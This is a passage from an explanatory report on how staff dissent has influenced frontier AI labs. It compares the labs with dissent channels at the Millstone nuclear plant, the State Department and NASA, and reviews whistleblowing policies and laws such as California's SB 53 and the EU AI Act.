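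Their proposed explanation is that a defensive measure puts people in a position to hold the company to it. Directors on a social responsibility committee expect blame if something goes wrong, so they look for problems. Outsiders can learn from reports what the company has promised. At an AI lab, a board safety committee created to calm the public might need information that only a worried researcher could provide.

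The relative gain came partly from a decline among the matched companies, which had seemed about equally likely to act but did not. These companies became significantly less receptive in the comparison of reports and when the two measures were combined. Activists may therefore make one company more receptive and another less so, depending on what each sets up in response. The study did not test whether attacks alone make companies more receptive on balance.

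The study also measured how companies treated shareholders, and a company could be polite to activist shareholders while punishing its own engineers. The attacks were mostly mild by the standards of 2026. Anyone who had held $2,000 of stock for a year could file a proposal, and shareholders hardly ever approved one. A company already planning to open up might also have set up a committee first. The researchers found no accompanying rise in the companies' social responsibility ratings, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

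### Google and Project Maven

The best-known case of AI staff changing a company's decision is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google joined the program in 2017, and employees objected internally. The press reported the company's role in March 2018. In April, more than 3,000 employees sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen employees resigned over the contract, and hundreds of academics publicly supported the protest.

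On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. A week later Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

Google's managers had feared a hostile outside reaction from the beginning. In a leaked email from September 2017, Fei-Fei Li, then chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the media would use any link between AI and weapons to damage the company. Greene reportedly told staff the following June that the backlash had been terrible for Google. The employees' objection therefore gained influence once the public knew about it, as the cost argument predicts.

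But the dissent came before most of the outside pressure and helped to create it. Google's staff enlisted public support, whereas an employee at a lab already under attack has to decide whether to side with people whom colleagues regard as enemies. The contract was also small, although executives hoped it would grow, and dropping it did not delay any important product. Nor did the concession last, because Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025.

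### The July 2026 petition

In July 2026, frontier lab employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international system capable of slowing AI development. It attracted far more attention than most internal memos. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported more than 1,200 signatures by July 30. Fortune counted more than 1,300 in September, and Curi gave the rounder figure of more than 1,000 in October. If the fired researchers are right that 394 signers worked at OpenAI, the company's employees made up about three in ten signers.

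Some signers were much blunter than the petition. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared rapid AI self-improvement to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that survival depended on slowing the race.

The companies hardly resisted. Anthropic had already suggested a coordinated slowdown in June. On July 29 Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, Amodei published an essay after Hubinger's warning in September calling on the industry to slow down.

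This is good evidence that signing was safe, but poor evidence that it changed anyone's mind. Altman instead attributed his concern to the attack on Hugging Face. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The petition also contained no demands of any single lab. Its signers accepted that competition made it impossible for one company to slow down alone, so an executive could support it without delaying any release.

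### Brockman's second donation

OpenAI employees had a clearer success against one of their own leaders. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums), backs candidates who favor light AI regulation. It announced that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, would give it $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. Brockman said the first donation was personal, but according to The Wall Street Journal, employees criticized it as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation.

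Outsiders gave those employees plenty of material for their criticism. In the spring of 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that Build American AI, a sister organization of the super PAC Leading the Future, was offering influencers money to warn about Chinese AI. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the AI "journalist" platform without its knowledge. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, describes these episodes in detail.

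An employee quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* said that OpenAI staff pressed Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. On June 1, Jason Kwon gave staff a preview of a blog post on the subject, according to internal Slack messages reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). The published post stated that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI.

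Ten days later, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He added that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of this only at the end of September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

Brockman's message is good evidence that staff mattered, because he apologized for the effect on them. But outsiders were angry as well. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) links the decision to "intense backlash", and a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, credited pressure from both inside and outside the company. We would expect this if outsiders had strengthened the internal critics.

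However, Leading the Future had said in February that the second donation would arrive by the end of March. It did not, so Brockman was already late by the time of the meeting with Lehane. Staff may have complained earlier, or their complaints may have turned a delay into a cancellation.

It was also an easy concession, because Brockman kept $25 million, OpenAI gave up nothing, and Leading the Future still had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The words "at this time" left room for a later gift. 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Taiwanese news report published after Brockman signed a White House safety accord in September, describes the couple as giving the group $25 million. That is probably the 2025 donation, but if it was a new one, the employees had won only a delay.

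Lovely was more skeptical in the newsletter in September than the Semafor headline suggests. He argued that OpenAI's leaders were putting layers between the company and the super PAC so that employees would not feel responsible for its tactics. Transformer reported some evidence for this. Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC, and the head of Build American AI had described OpenAI as one of his funders in a text message a month before the blog post. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company provided any money. Still, some employees were pleased with the post, and one researcher looked forward to showing it to congressional staff.

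Other employees wanted more than a statement, and in July a group of them said they would pool over $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that political donations by OpenAI's workers had put them on the same side as Anthropic, their main competitor.

### Bills in Illinois and California

OpenAI changed its position on legislation too. It had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees said they were disappointed, it stopped supporting that bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger one that requires more transparency. Later, it supported a California bill on independent audits at the last minute.

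Employees told Curi that they had helped bring about this change. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company has a lot of internal debate, but that the growing capabilities of its technology ultimately determine its policy positions. Other sources close to the companies said that a political backlash and safety incidents had led executives to see some regulation as inevitable and to want to shape it.

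The Illinois reversal is better evidence of staff influence than the California endorsement. The reversal came before June, and OpenAI did not disclose the Hugging Face attack until late July, so the attack can't explain the reversal, although the political backlash could. The California endorsement probably came after the summer's break-ins, when opposing audits would have looked terrible whatever the staff thought.

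These successes may have made OpenAI new enemies. One source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner. But if officials decide that safety staff make a company unreliable, its leaders will have a new motive to keep those staff out of policy discussions.

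### Decisions about training and release

Donations and bills are peripheral to a lab's business. There is much less evidence about decisions on which models to train and release, which worry safety staff most. In November 2026 Axios reported a split between researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, which summarized the report, some researchers thought AI was close enough to a critical threshold that companies should pause training new models. Staff also accused management of putting the race ahead of safety.

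Both companies kept developing more powerful systems, though they restricted access to some models, citing the models' hacking abilities. After Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei said the company would not speed up training and deployment until it was confident enough in its models' safety. That fell well short of the pause some researchers wanted. But other experts believed that people could keep control of much more capable AI, so a manager who rejected a pause was not necessarily ignoring the whole staff.

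The race between labs explains this pattern fairly well, since a state law applies to competitors too and canceling a donation doesn't slow a lab down. Public pressure on one lab does little to make pausing training more attractive, because its rivals would keep training.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Outsiders could help OpenAI's staff over the super PAC because journalists could investigate it, but the researchers in the Axios report were worried mainly about their companies' unreleased models. An employee can't seek public support in an argument about such a model without revealing confidential information, and the October dismissals showed the danger of doing so.

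Lovely thinks staff have influenced how OpenAI handles safety incidents. In Obsolete, he argues that the company was relatively open about the Hugging Face attack because hiding it would have turned employees against their leaders. That is plausible, but OpenAI had good reason to be open anyway, because Hugging Face could have announced the break-in itself.

It would be better evidence if a lab postponed a major training run because its own researchers objected, before an accident or a regulator forced it to. Anthropic's decision to delay its next large training run may be an example, but nobody has shown publicly whether staff objections were the reason.

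## Dissent channels in other organizations under attack

Staff at a lab can't argue in public about an unreleased model, so they need a way to object inside the company that still works when managers feel embattled. The Millstone nuclear plant and NASA tried to build one after failures that brought them harsh scrutiny. The State Department has had a dissent channel for more than half a century, including periods when the White House treated its diplomats as opponents.

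### Retaliation at Millstone

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone, on the Connecticut coast. By the end of March 1996 all three were shut, and George Galatis, an engineer who objected to the way Millstone handled used fuel, had appeared on the cover of Time. A State of Connecticut council complained of the company's "ineffective and arrogant approach" to running its nuclear plants and faulted the federal regulator for being slow to respond to employees.

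The company already had a channel for objections, the Nuclear Safety Concerns Program. In January 1996 the company's own reviewers concluded that the program was ineffective and that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns. Reviewers had been reaching similar conclusions since 1991. These findings appear in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996). The NRC, which licenses American reactors, found in its own ten-year review that employees brought it an average of 42 allegations a year. Employees also believed that the company did not properly discipline managers who retaliated.

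The NRC had confirmed many of the allegations and cited the company for violations, but this had little effect. Employees at Millstone were still afraid to speak up, even though they had a dissent channel, a regulator they could go to directly and a legal ban on retaliation.

### What the regulator ordered

On October 24, 1996, the NRC ordered that no Millstone reactor could restart until the company had a plan for handling safety concerns and protecting those who raised them. The company also had to pay for an independent overseer approved by the NRC. The overseer's staff could not include anyone who had been involved in the work they would judge.

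The overseer could go anywhere on the site, review technical disputes, investigate alleged harassment and survey employees. It reported to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least once a quarter, so managers could not soften bad news before the regulator saw it. The company had to respond to every recommendation. If an employee would not approach either the company or the NRC, the overseer had to accept the allegation and pass it to the NRC.

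The utility proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved the choice. The firm's contract barred it from working for the utility for 12 months after the order ended, which gave it less reason to write flattering reports.

The company also rebuilt its own program. Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, reported that the concerns staff had grown from three or four people to about 25. A panel of employees surveyed about 300 colleagues every quarter and ran quick surveys after well-known incidents to see whether people had become afraid. The panel's approval was one of the conditions for restarting.

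Another new body, the Executive Review Board, examined any proposed reprimand, suspension, demotion or dismissal before it took effect, to check that it was not retaliation and would not frighten others. The company created the board after an incident in the summer of 1997, when managers took action against two valve contractors, then decided the action had been inappropriate and reversed it. By then the NRC had been supervising the company's treatment of dissenters for most of a year.

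### Whether Millstone improved

Employees' average rating of their managers, on a scale from 1 to 8, rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.70 in June 1997 and 5.80 that November. About nine-tenths of the improvement came before July 1997, when the NRC approved the detailed plan of the overseer, Little Harbor. By then the company had replaced key managers and started its new program, which probably explains more of the rise than anything Little Harbor did. The trouble over the contractors came just after the June survey, so a serious case can occur even when the average rating is good.

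The company's count of problem areas fell from 33 in mid-1997 to nine in March 1998, but it had meanwhile stopped listing problems that it caught early. Callan's staff noticed this and warned that the count might no longer be a useful measure.

The NRC let one reactor restart in the summer of 1998. The following January, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) recommended ending the oversight. Allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially over four or five months. Fear could have explained the drop, but in surveys the overwhelming majority of employees said they were willing to raise concerns, and most who had used the program said they would use it again. NRC Commissioner Diaz (1999) agreed in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010* that the improvement had lasted.

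Travers still saw "some fragility" in the new arrangements. The company asked to drop the 12-month ban so it could keep hiring Little Harbor. The NRC's staff did not object because they thought the firm had proved its independence, but the chance of another contract gives a consultant a reason to soften its criticism.

The strongest part of the order was probably the threat that Millstone would stay shut. A closed reactor earns nothing, and managers who had put up with years of citations now had to satisfy their own employees before they could sell electricity again. *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (The Day, 2021) reports that Dominion, a later owner, said the plant still had a concerns program outside the normal management chain, "as every nuclear plant has".

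### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's dissent channel also began with a fight over whether to punish dissenters. In 1970 a group of young diplomats signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia. The Foreign Service Journal (2011), the magazine of the diplomats' union, counts 20 signers, while the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* counts 50. President Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire them. The department refused, although The Foreign Service Journal (2023) describes intense pressure to silence them.

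In February 1971 the US State Department gave its officers the right to submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty". Within weeks Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, forwarded a telegram in which his staff condemned American silence about killings by the Pakistani army. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger were furious, and Blood soon lost his post.

The first detailed instructions came that November and stressed that dissent should stay inside the department, at least at first. The New York Times suggested the same month that the channel's purpose was to stop leaks. According to the American Foreign Service Association's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, the chair of an internal discussion group objected that nobody had to act on a dissent. In April 1972 the department made the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house strategists, responsible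 for acting on dissents.

The State Department's Dissent Channel covers only substantive questions of foreign policy, so a diplomat can't use it to complain about management. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) explains that Policy Planning must acknowledge a message within two working days and give a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998) made anyone who retaliated against a message's author, or revealed the author's name to unauthorized people, subject to discipline.

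These rules guarantee a reply but do not delay the policy. Sixty working days is about 12 weeks, and in that time a war may start or an agency may close.

### The travel-ban cable

On January 27, 2017, President Trump signed an order that temporarily barred most citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States. Diplomats circulated a dissent message among embassies, arguing that the ban would not make the country safer and would offend allies. About 1,000 people signed it. On January 30, before the State Department had formally received the message, reporters asked the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, about it. He said the diplomats "should either get with the program or they can go".

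The department's manual forbade reprisal, but Spicer did not work for the department. No mass dismissal followed, so the ban may technically have held, but a diplomat who saw the remark on television could still conclude that signing the next message would be risky. The channel's confidentiality had also failed, as it was likely to with 1,000 signers.

The diplomats' message did not change the policy. Lawsuits by states and private groups had far more effect. A federal judge blocked the order within a week, the administration rewrote it twice, and the Supreme Court upheld the third version in 2018.

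A message from Kabul in July 2021 got a better reception. Twenty-three diplomats warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse and urged the State Department to speed up evacuations. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read it and replied. After the collapse, House Republicans demanded a copy. Blinken resisted for months, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissenters, and eventually let committee members read a version without the names. A dissent that turns out to be right is very useful to a leader's opponents, so leaders have a reason to wish nobody had written it.

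Diplomats disagree about how often the State Department's dissent channel works. A 2023 article in *The Foreign Service Journal* defending the channel argued that dissents have prompted policy reviews and shifted timetables. *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a review of channels at six federal agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found few public success stories. Many employees considered the channels a waste of time and feared retaliation, although some who had used them reported none. The State Department keeps the messages secret, so outsiders can't easily check how often its channel works.

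Employees can see a channel as a waste of time even if it protects them well. In the earlier model, suppose a channel cuts the chance of punishment (*q*) from 0.20 to 0.05, but the chance of changing the decision (*p*) is only 0.01. With the same values as before, the expected benefit of speaking is 1 and the expected loss is 1.5, so the employee still says nothing.

### The channel in 2025 and 2026

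In March 2025, ten officers from the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) sent a dissent message opposing the dismantling of USAID. The administration dismantled it anyway. The Foreign Service Journal's *Defending Development* (2026) reports that the officers later won their union's award for constructive dissent. At least one of the ten lost his job, but this is not evidence of retaliation, since USAID laid off nearly everyone. Another, Heather Wirick, told the magazine that she had spoken up "in a time of fear, repression, and surveillance".

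The channel still exists on paper. State Department rules revised in January 2026 mention it and exempt its messages from the review required for public statements. But the people who are supposed to enforce its protections are in a weaker position. The department's inspector general is responsible for investigating abuses of the channel, and Trump fired the incumbent in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

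The American Foreign Service Association surveyed its active-duty members in August and September 2026 and received 1,061 responses. About 97 percent of respondents reported lower morale, according to Heckman (2026), in *Shrinking diplomatic workforce fears career expertise being sidelined by political leadership*. The union's *Trust is Gone* (2026) adds that some felt they had to make their reports from abroad fit Washington's political views, and that unwelcome news went unreported. Unhappy members may have been more likely to answer, and the union was campaigning against the administration's changes. The survey also followed mass layoffs, which would have lowered morale even if everyone had felt free to disagree.

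Other accounts describe similar fears. AlterNet summarized a Politico report that the State Department now considers officials' "fidelity" to the administration's goals when deciding on promotions. In *The Censorship Machine*, Curlee (2026) argued that national security staff had learned from public retaliation to keep quiet. Of all the cases here, the State Department's most closely resembles the external hostility that labs experience, but it differs greatly in that the hostile officials are also the diplomats' superiors and so control the dissent channel.

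### NASA after Columbia

A piece of foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch on January 16, 2003. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage, but managers never obtained any. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email warning of a possible grave hazard but did not send it. He later told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. On February 1 the shuttle broke up during reentry, killing all seven astronauts.

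The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that NASA's culture had contributed to the disaster as much as the foam had. The shuttle program funded the safety staff who were supposed to check it. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. NASA had also set a deadline of February 19, 2004, for finishing the core of the space station, and had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it.

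The board recommended a separate technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. After some unsuccessful attempts, NASA gave this role to engineers, safety specialists and medical staff who report outside the projects they review. A project manager can't waive a safety requirement without their agreement.

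NASA also created a formal process for dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, accept it while noting the disagreement, or ask for a higher-level review. If they ask for a review, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. Both sides must approve the account, so a manager can't weaken an engineer's objection when passing it up. The account goes to the next level of both the project's management and the technical authority, and can continue up to the head of the agency.

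The new system had a public test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off its fuel tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely that July. Scolese's vote evidently did not ruin his career, since he later served as NASA's acting head.

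In February 2009, objections delayed a launch. A piece of a valve had broken on an earlier flight, and engineers could not yet show that another break would be harmless. The review lasted well into the evening. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran it, let the engineers keep arguing, although he must have known how long that would take. Managers then postponed the flight for more analysis and testing, and it launched on March 15.

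These cases show that the route could work when NASA's leaders wanted it to. They are weaker evidence about an organization under attack, since by 2006 the agency had public sympathy and strongly wanted not to lose another crew. In July 2025, during deep budget and staff cuts, more than 280 scientists and current and former NASA employees signed a public declaration of dissent, many of them anonymously, that warned against weakening the technical authority, among other things. NASA's formal route was little help to them against a White House policy because it deals with decisions such as whether a valve is safe.

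### Company hotlines and later lawsuits

Three cases can't show how dissent channels perform in general. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 listed US companies through one supplier's hotline system. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

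*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes an earlier draft of the two researchers' paper and gives the size of the effect. Companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between companies, had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

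This contradicts the common assumption that many complaints mean a badly run company. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, without the hotline having prevented anything. Companies with heavier hotline use were also more profitable and tended to have stronger corporate governance. The researchers could not read the text of the reports, but nearly 55 percent concerned personnel matters such as harassment and only 8.1 percent concerned workplace safety. Few can have resembled an argument about whether a new technology is too dangerous to release.

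Stubben and Welch also noted that companies have a reason to neglect their hotlines, because opponents in court can demand the records. A company that expects to be sued would have the strongest reason. Their results suggest that such a company would be making a mistake by neglecting its hotline, at least on average.

### Assigned critics and real ones

A company could appoint someone to argue against each decision, so that dissent doesn't depend on brave employees. The Catholic Church did this for centuries with its devil's advocate, who made the case against proposed saints. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested how well the practice works.

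Nemeth described her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants in groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed by computer how much money an injured person should get. Everyone initially favored less than $150,000. The messages they saw from the others were scripted. In some groups, one member argued for a much larger sum with apparent conviction, and in others the same member made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their initial view.

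*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups knew that the first advocate believed the assigned argument and that the second did not, but knew nothing about the third's views. They discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed solutions. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the advocates, even the one known to believe the argument, who used the same words as the dissenter.

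Nemeth's explanation is that people don't take an exchange with an appointed critic seriously because they can't change the mind of someone who is playing a part. That seems plausible, but the experiments involved strangers typing about a problem that had no consequences for them. Unlike a real dissenter in a company, they had no boss to fear, so an appointed critic may still be useful if the alternative is silence.

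Appointing a critic may also help when people already disagree. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two options over several rounds. Groups were less inclined to keep putting more money into one option when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. So the technique may help real dissenters be heard, even if it can't replace them.

### Features that kept objections moving

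The three channels differ most in what happens after someone objects.

| | Who hears the objection | What must happen next | Who protects the objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Millstone, 1996–1999** | Concerns program, overseer or NRC | The company answers each of the overseer's recommendations, and cannot restart until the NRC is satisfied | The NRC and the overseer, with an internal board checking discipline |
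| **State Department** | Policy Planning, under the secretary | A reply within 30 to 60 working days, while the policy continues | The department and its inspector general |
| **NASA** | Managers and a separate technical authority | Successively higher levels review it until someone settles it | NASA's own leaders |

The Millstone and NASA cases both support sending dissent to someone outside the chain of command, but that person also had to understand the subject. The NRC required Millstone's overseer to have the expertise to audit technical reviews, and NASA's technical authority consists largely of engineers. The State Department's Policy Planning staff has the expertise, but it works for the same secretary whose policy the diplomat is criticizing.

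All three organizations have some duty to answer dissent. At the State Department, this achieves little if the decision goes ahead in the meantime. At Millstone and NASA, an unresolved concern could stop a restart or launch that managers badly wanted, so they had to deal with the objection while it could still make a difference. This power to stop work is also the costliest feature, since a mistaken objection can cause an expensive delay, and it is the one a company in a race would resist most.

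The main evidence for having an outsider enforce protections for dissenters is Millstone's history before and after 1996 and the State Department's failures. Millstone's managers could not be trusted to police themselves, and the State Department can't discipline a White House spokesman. An enforcer whom the leader can dismiss, such as an inspector general, protects staff much less when they need it. NASA managed without an outside enforcer in 2006, but the dissenters, Scolese and O'Connor, were among its most senior officials, and a junior engineer would have had more to fear.

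Practicing dissent in calm times has the least support, because nobody has shown that organizations that did so listened better once outsiders attacked them. The Columbia board wanted shuttle managers to rehearse uncertain emergencies that would require them to consult engineers across the agency, and NASA began such exercises. The crew training that Plotnick and Turoff recommended against threat-rigidity likewise teaches junior members to speak up and captains to listen. At Millstone, employees took about 14 concerns a month to the rebuilt program in 1997, including complaints about harassment and ordinary workplace hazards. Seeing a small complaint handled well gives employees more reason to trust the program with a serious one.

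### Channels that absorb dissent

A dissent channel can also make dissenters easier to ignore. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House in the 1960s, described in a 1968 essay how this happened during the Vietnam War. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, expressed doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to be the in-house devil's advocate. Ball felt he had done his duty, the others felt they had heard the opposing view, and the war escalated. Hirschman used the example in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* to show how an official role can make a dissenter predictable and therefore harmless.

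The State Department created its Dissent Channel a few years later, and the emphasis on keeping dissent in-house suggests it may have served a similar purpose under Nixon. An overruled objection doesn't prove that a channel serves this purpose, since the objector can be wrong. Griffin overruled two senior officials in 2006, but engineers at the same agency won a delay less than three years later. Ball had no such success on Vietnam while in office, and neither did Bill Moyers, an aide to President Johnson who also had doubts about the bombing. According to Thomson, Johnson used to greet Moyers at meetings with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."

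## Dissent channels at frontier AI labs

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking for better ways to raise concerns. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* reports that eleven signers were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws protect people who report crimes and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

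The letter made four requests. Companies should give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk. They should create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They should let staff criticize them openly, as long as the critics protect trade secrets. They should not punish anyone who publicly discloses confidential information about a risk after the other routes have failed.

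OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee on its board, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline was two months old, and its reports went to the company, but the signers wanted a way to raise concerns that didn't depend on the company's good faith.

Some signers continued their careers at AI labs. Neel Nanda stayed at Google DeepMind, where he runs a research team, and two of the OpenAI signers later joined Anthropic, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

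### What four companies offer

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) collects companies' answers to a questionnaire about their reporting policies. The table combines those answers with documents published by OpenAI and Anthropic. The fourth company is Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, whose answers are from 2025 and may be outdated.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
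|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published policy** | Yes, in full | Only for breaches of its main safety policy | Google's code of conduct, but not the internal policies | No |
| **Who receives a concern** | Compliance team | Responsible Scaling Officer, for breaches of the safety policy | Ethics, compliance, legal or HR staff, or an outside party | Manager, legal or HR staff |
| **Anonymity** | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through an outside firm's system | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with no safeguards specified |
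| **Board** | Compliance may refer a concern to the safety committee | Members hear complaints about the officer | Staff may report to a member or committee | Not listed as a recipient |
| **Outsiders** | Government authorities | Broad protection, by its own account | Broad protection, by its own account | Regulators |

The most detailed public document is the *Raising Concerns Policy* that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January. It sets a firmer timetable for misconduct reports than for safety concerns. Someone who reports fraud or harassment can expect an acknowledgment within two business days, a fact-finding inquiry and normally an update within 30 days. The Compliance team and subject experts review safety concerns, but this review has no deadline and does not count as a formal investigation.

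The reviewers check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, they can close the matter. If not, they may refer it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee, but the employee can't require a referral. OpenAI reasons, correctly, that safety questions require a lot of context and that people can disagree in good faith. But under this process, an employee who thinks well-informed executives made a terrible decision can't appeal further inside the company.

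OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to any government authority without telling the company first, but treats disclosing confidential information to other outsiders, including journalists, as misconduct. In the questionnaire, however, OpenAI chose the option for full protection of outside disclosures, which covered journalists and civil-society groups as well as regulators. OpenAI's explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose the same option, so their answers may also overstate the protection in their policies.

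AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab. AIWI had sent the company detailed suggestions beforehand, so it was partly judging its own advice.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company promises as its models become more dangerous. AIWI noted that outside research partners and evaluators also seem able to use the anonymous line, which is unusual. But the line covers only that policy, and Anthropic's rules on other kinds of wrongdoing were not public.

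In its answers, Google DeepMind promises the most. Staff can take concerns straight to a board member, and should get an acknowledgment within seven days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. If the company misses a deadline, staff may take the matter to a regulator. Outsiders can't check these promises without seeing the internal policies. xAI promised the least, because its policy covered only violations of law, which left out most of what had worried the letter's signers.

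### What California law protects

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives some of these promises legal force. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains who can use the law and for what.

Any employee may report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior, and SB 53 created several new violations to report. A large developer breaks the law if it makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own published safety framework. Developers must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

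A smaller group, called covered employees, may also report a danger when no law has been broken. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The category could include most of a lab's security and safety staff or only a few specialists, and a court may have to decide. The act does not protect contractors, although labs often hire them to test models.

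The danger must also come from a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The Institute for Law & AI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, but it's hard to make a reasonable estimate of how many people an untested model might kill.

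Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous internal reporting process for covered employees. The company must send monthly updates to the person who filed a report and tell its board about reports and responses every quarter. This makes it harder for managers to suppress a warning, because directors will eventually hear about it.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under SB 53, which makes it easier to win by shifting part of the burden of proof to the employer. The state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation. Before the law passed, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended protecting outside evaluators as well as whistleblowers, but the law does not protect evaluators from retaliation.

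### European and federal law

The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act. Those rules protect a much wider group than California's, including contractors, job applicants and shareholders. They also protect someone who goes to the press after reporting to the company or an authority and seeing no appropriate action in time. Otherwise, the person must reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or let evidence disappear.

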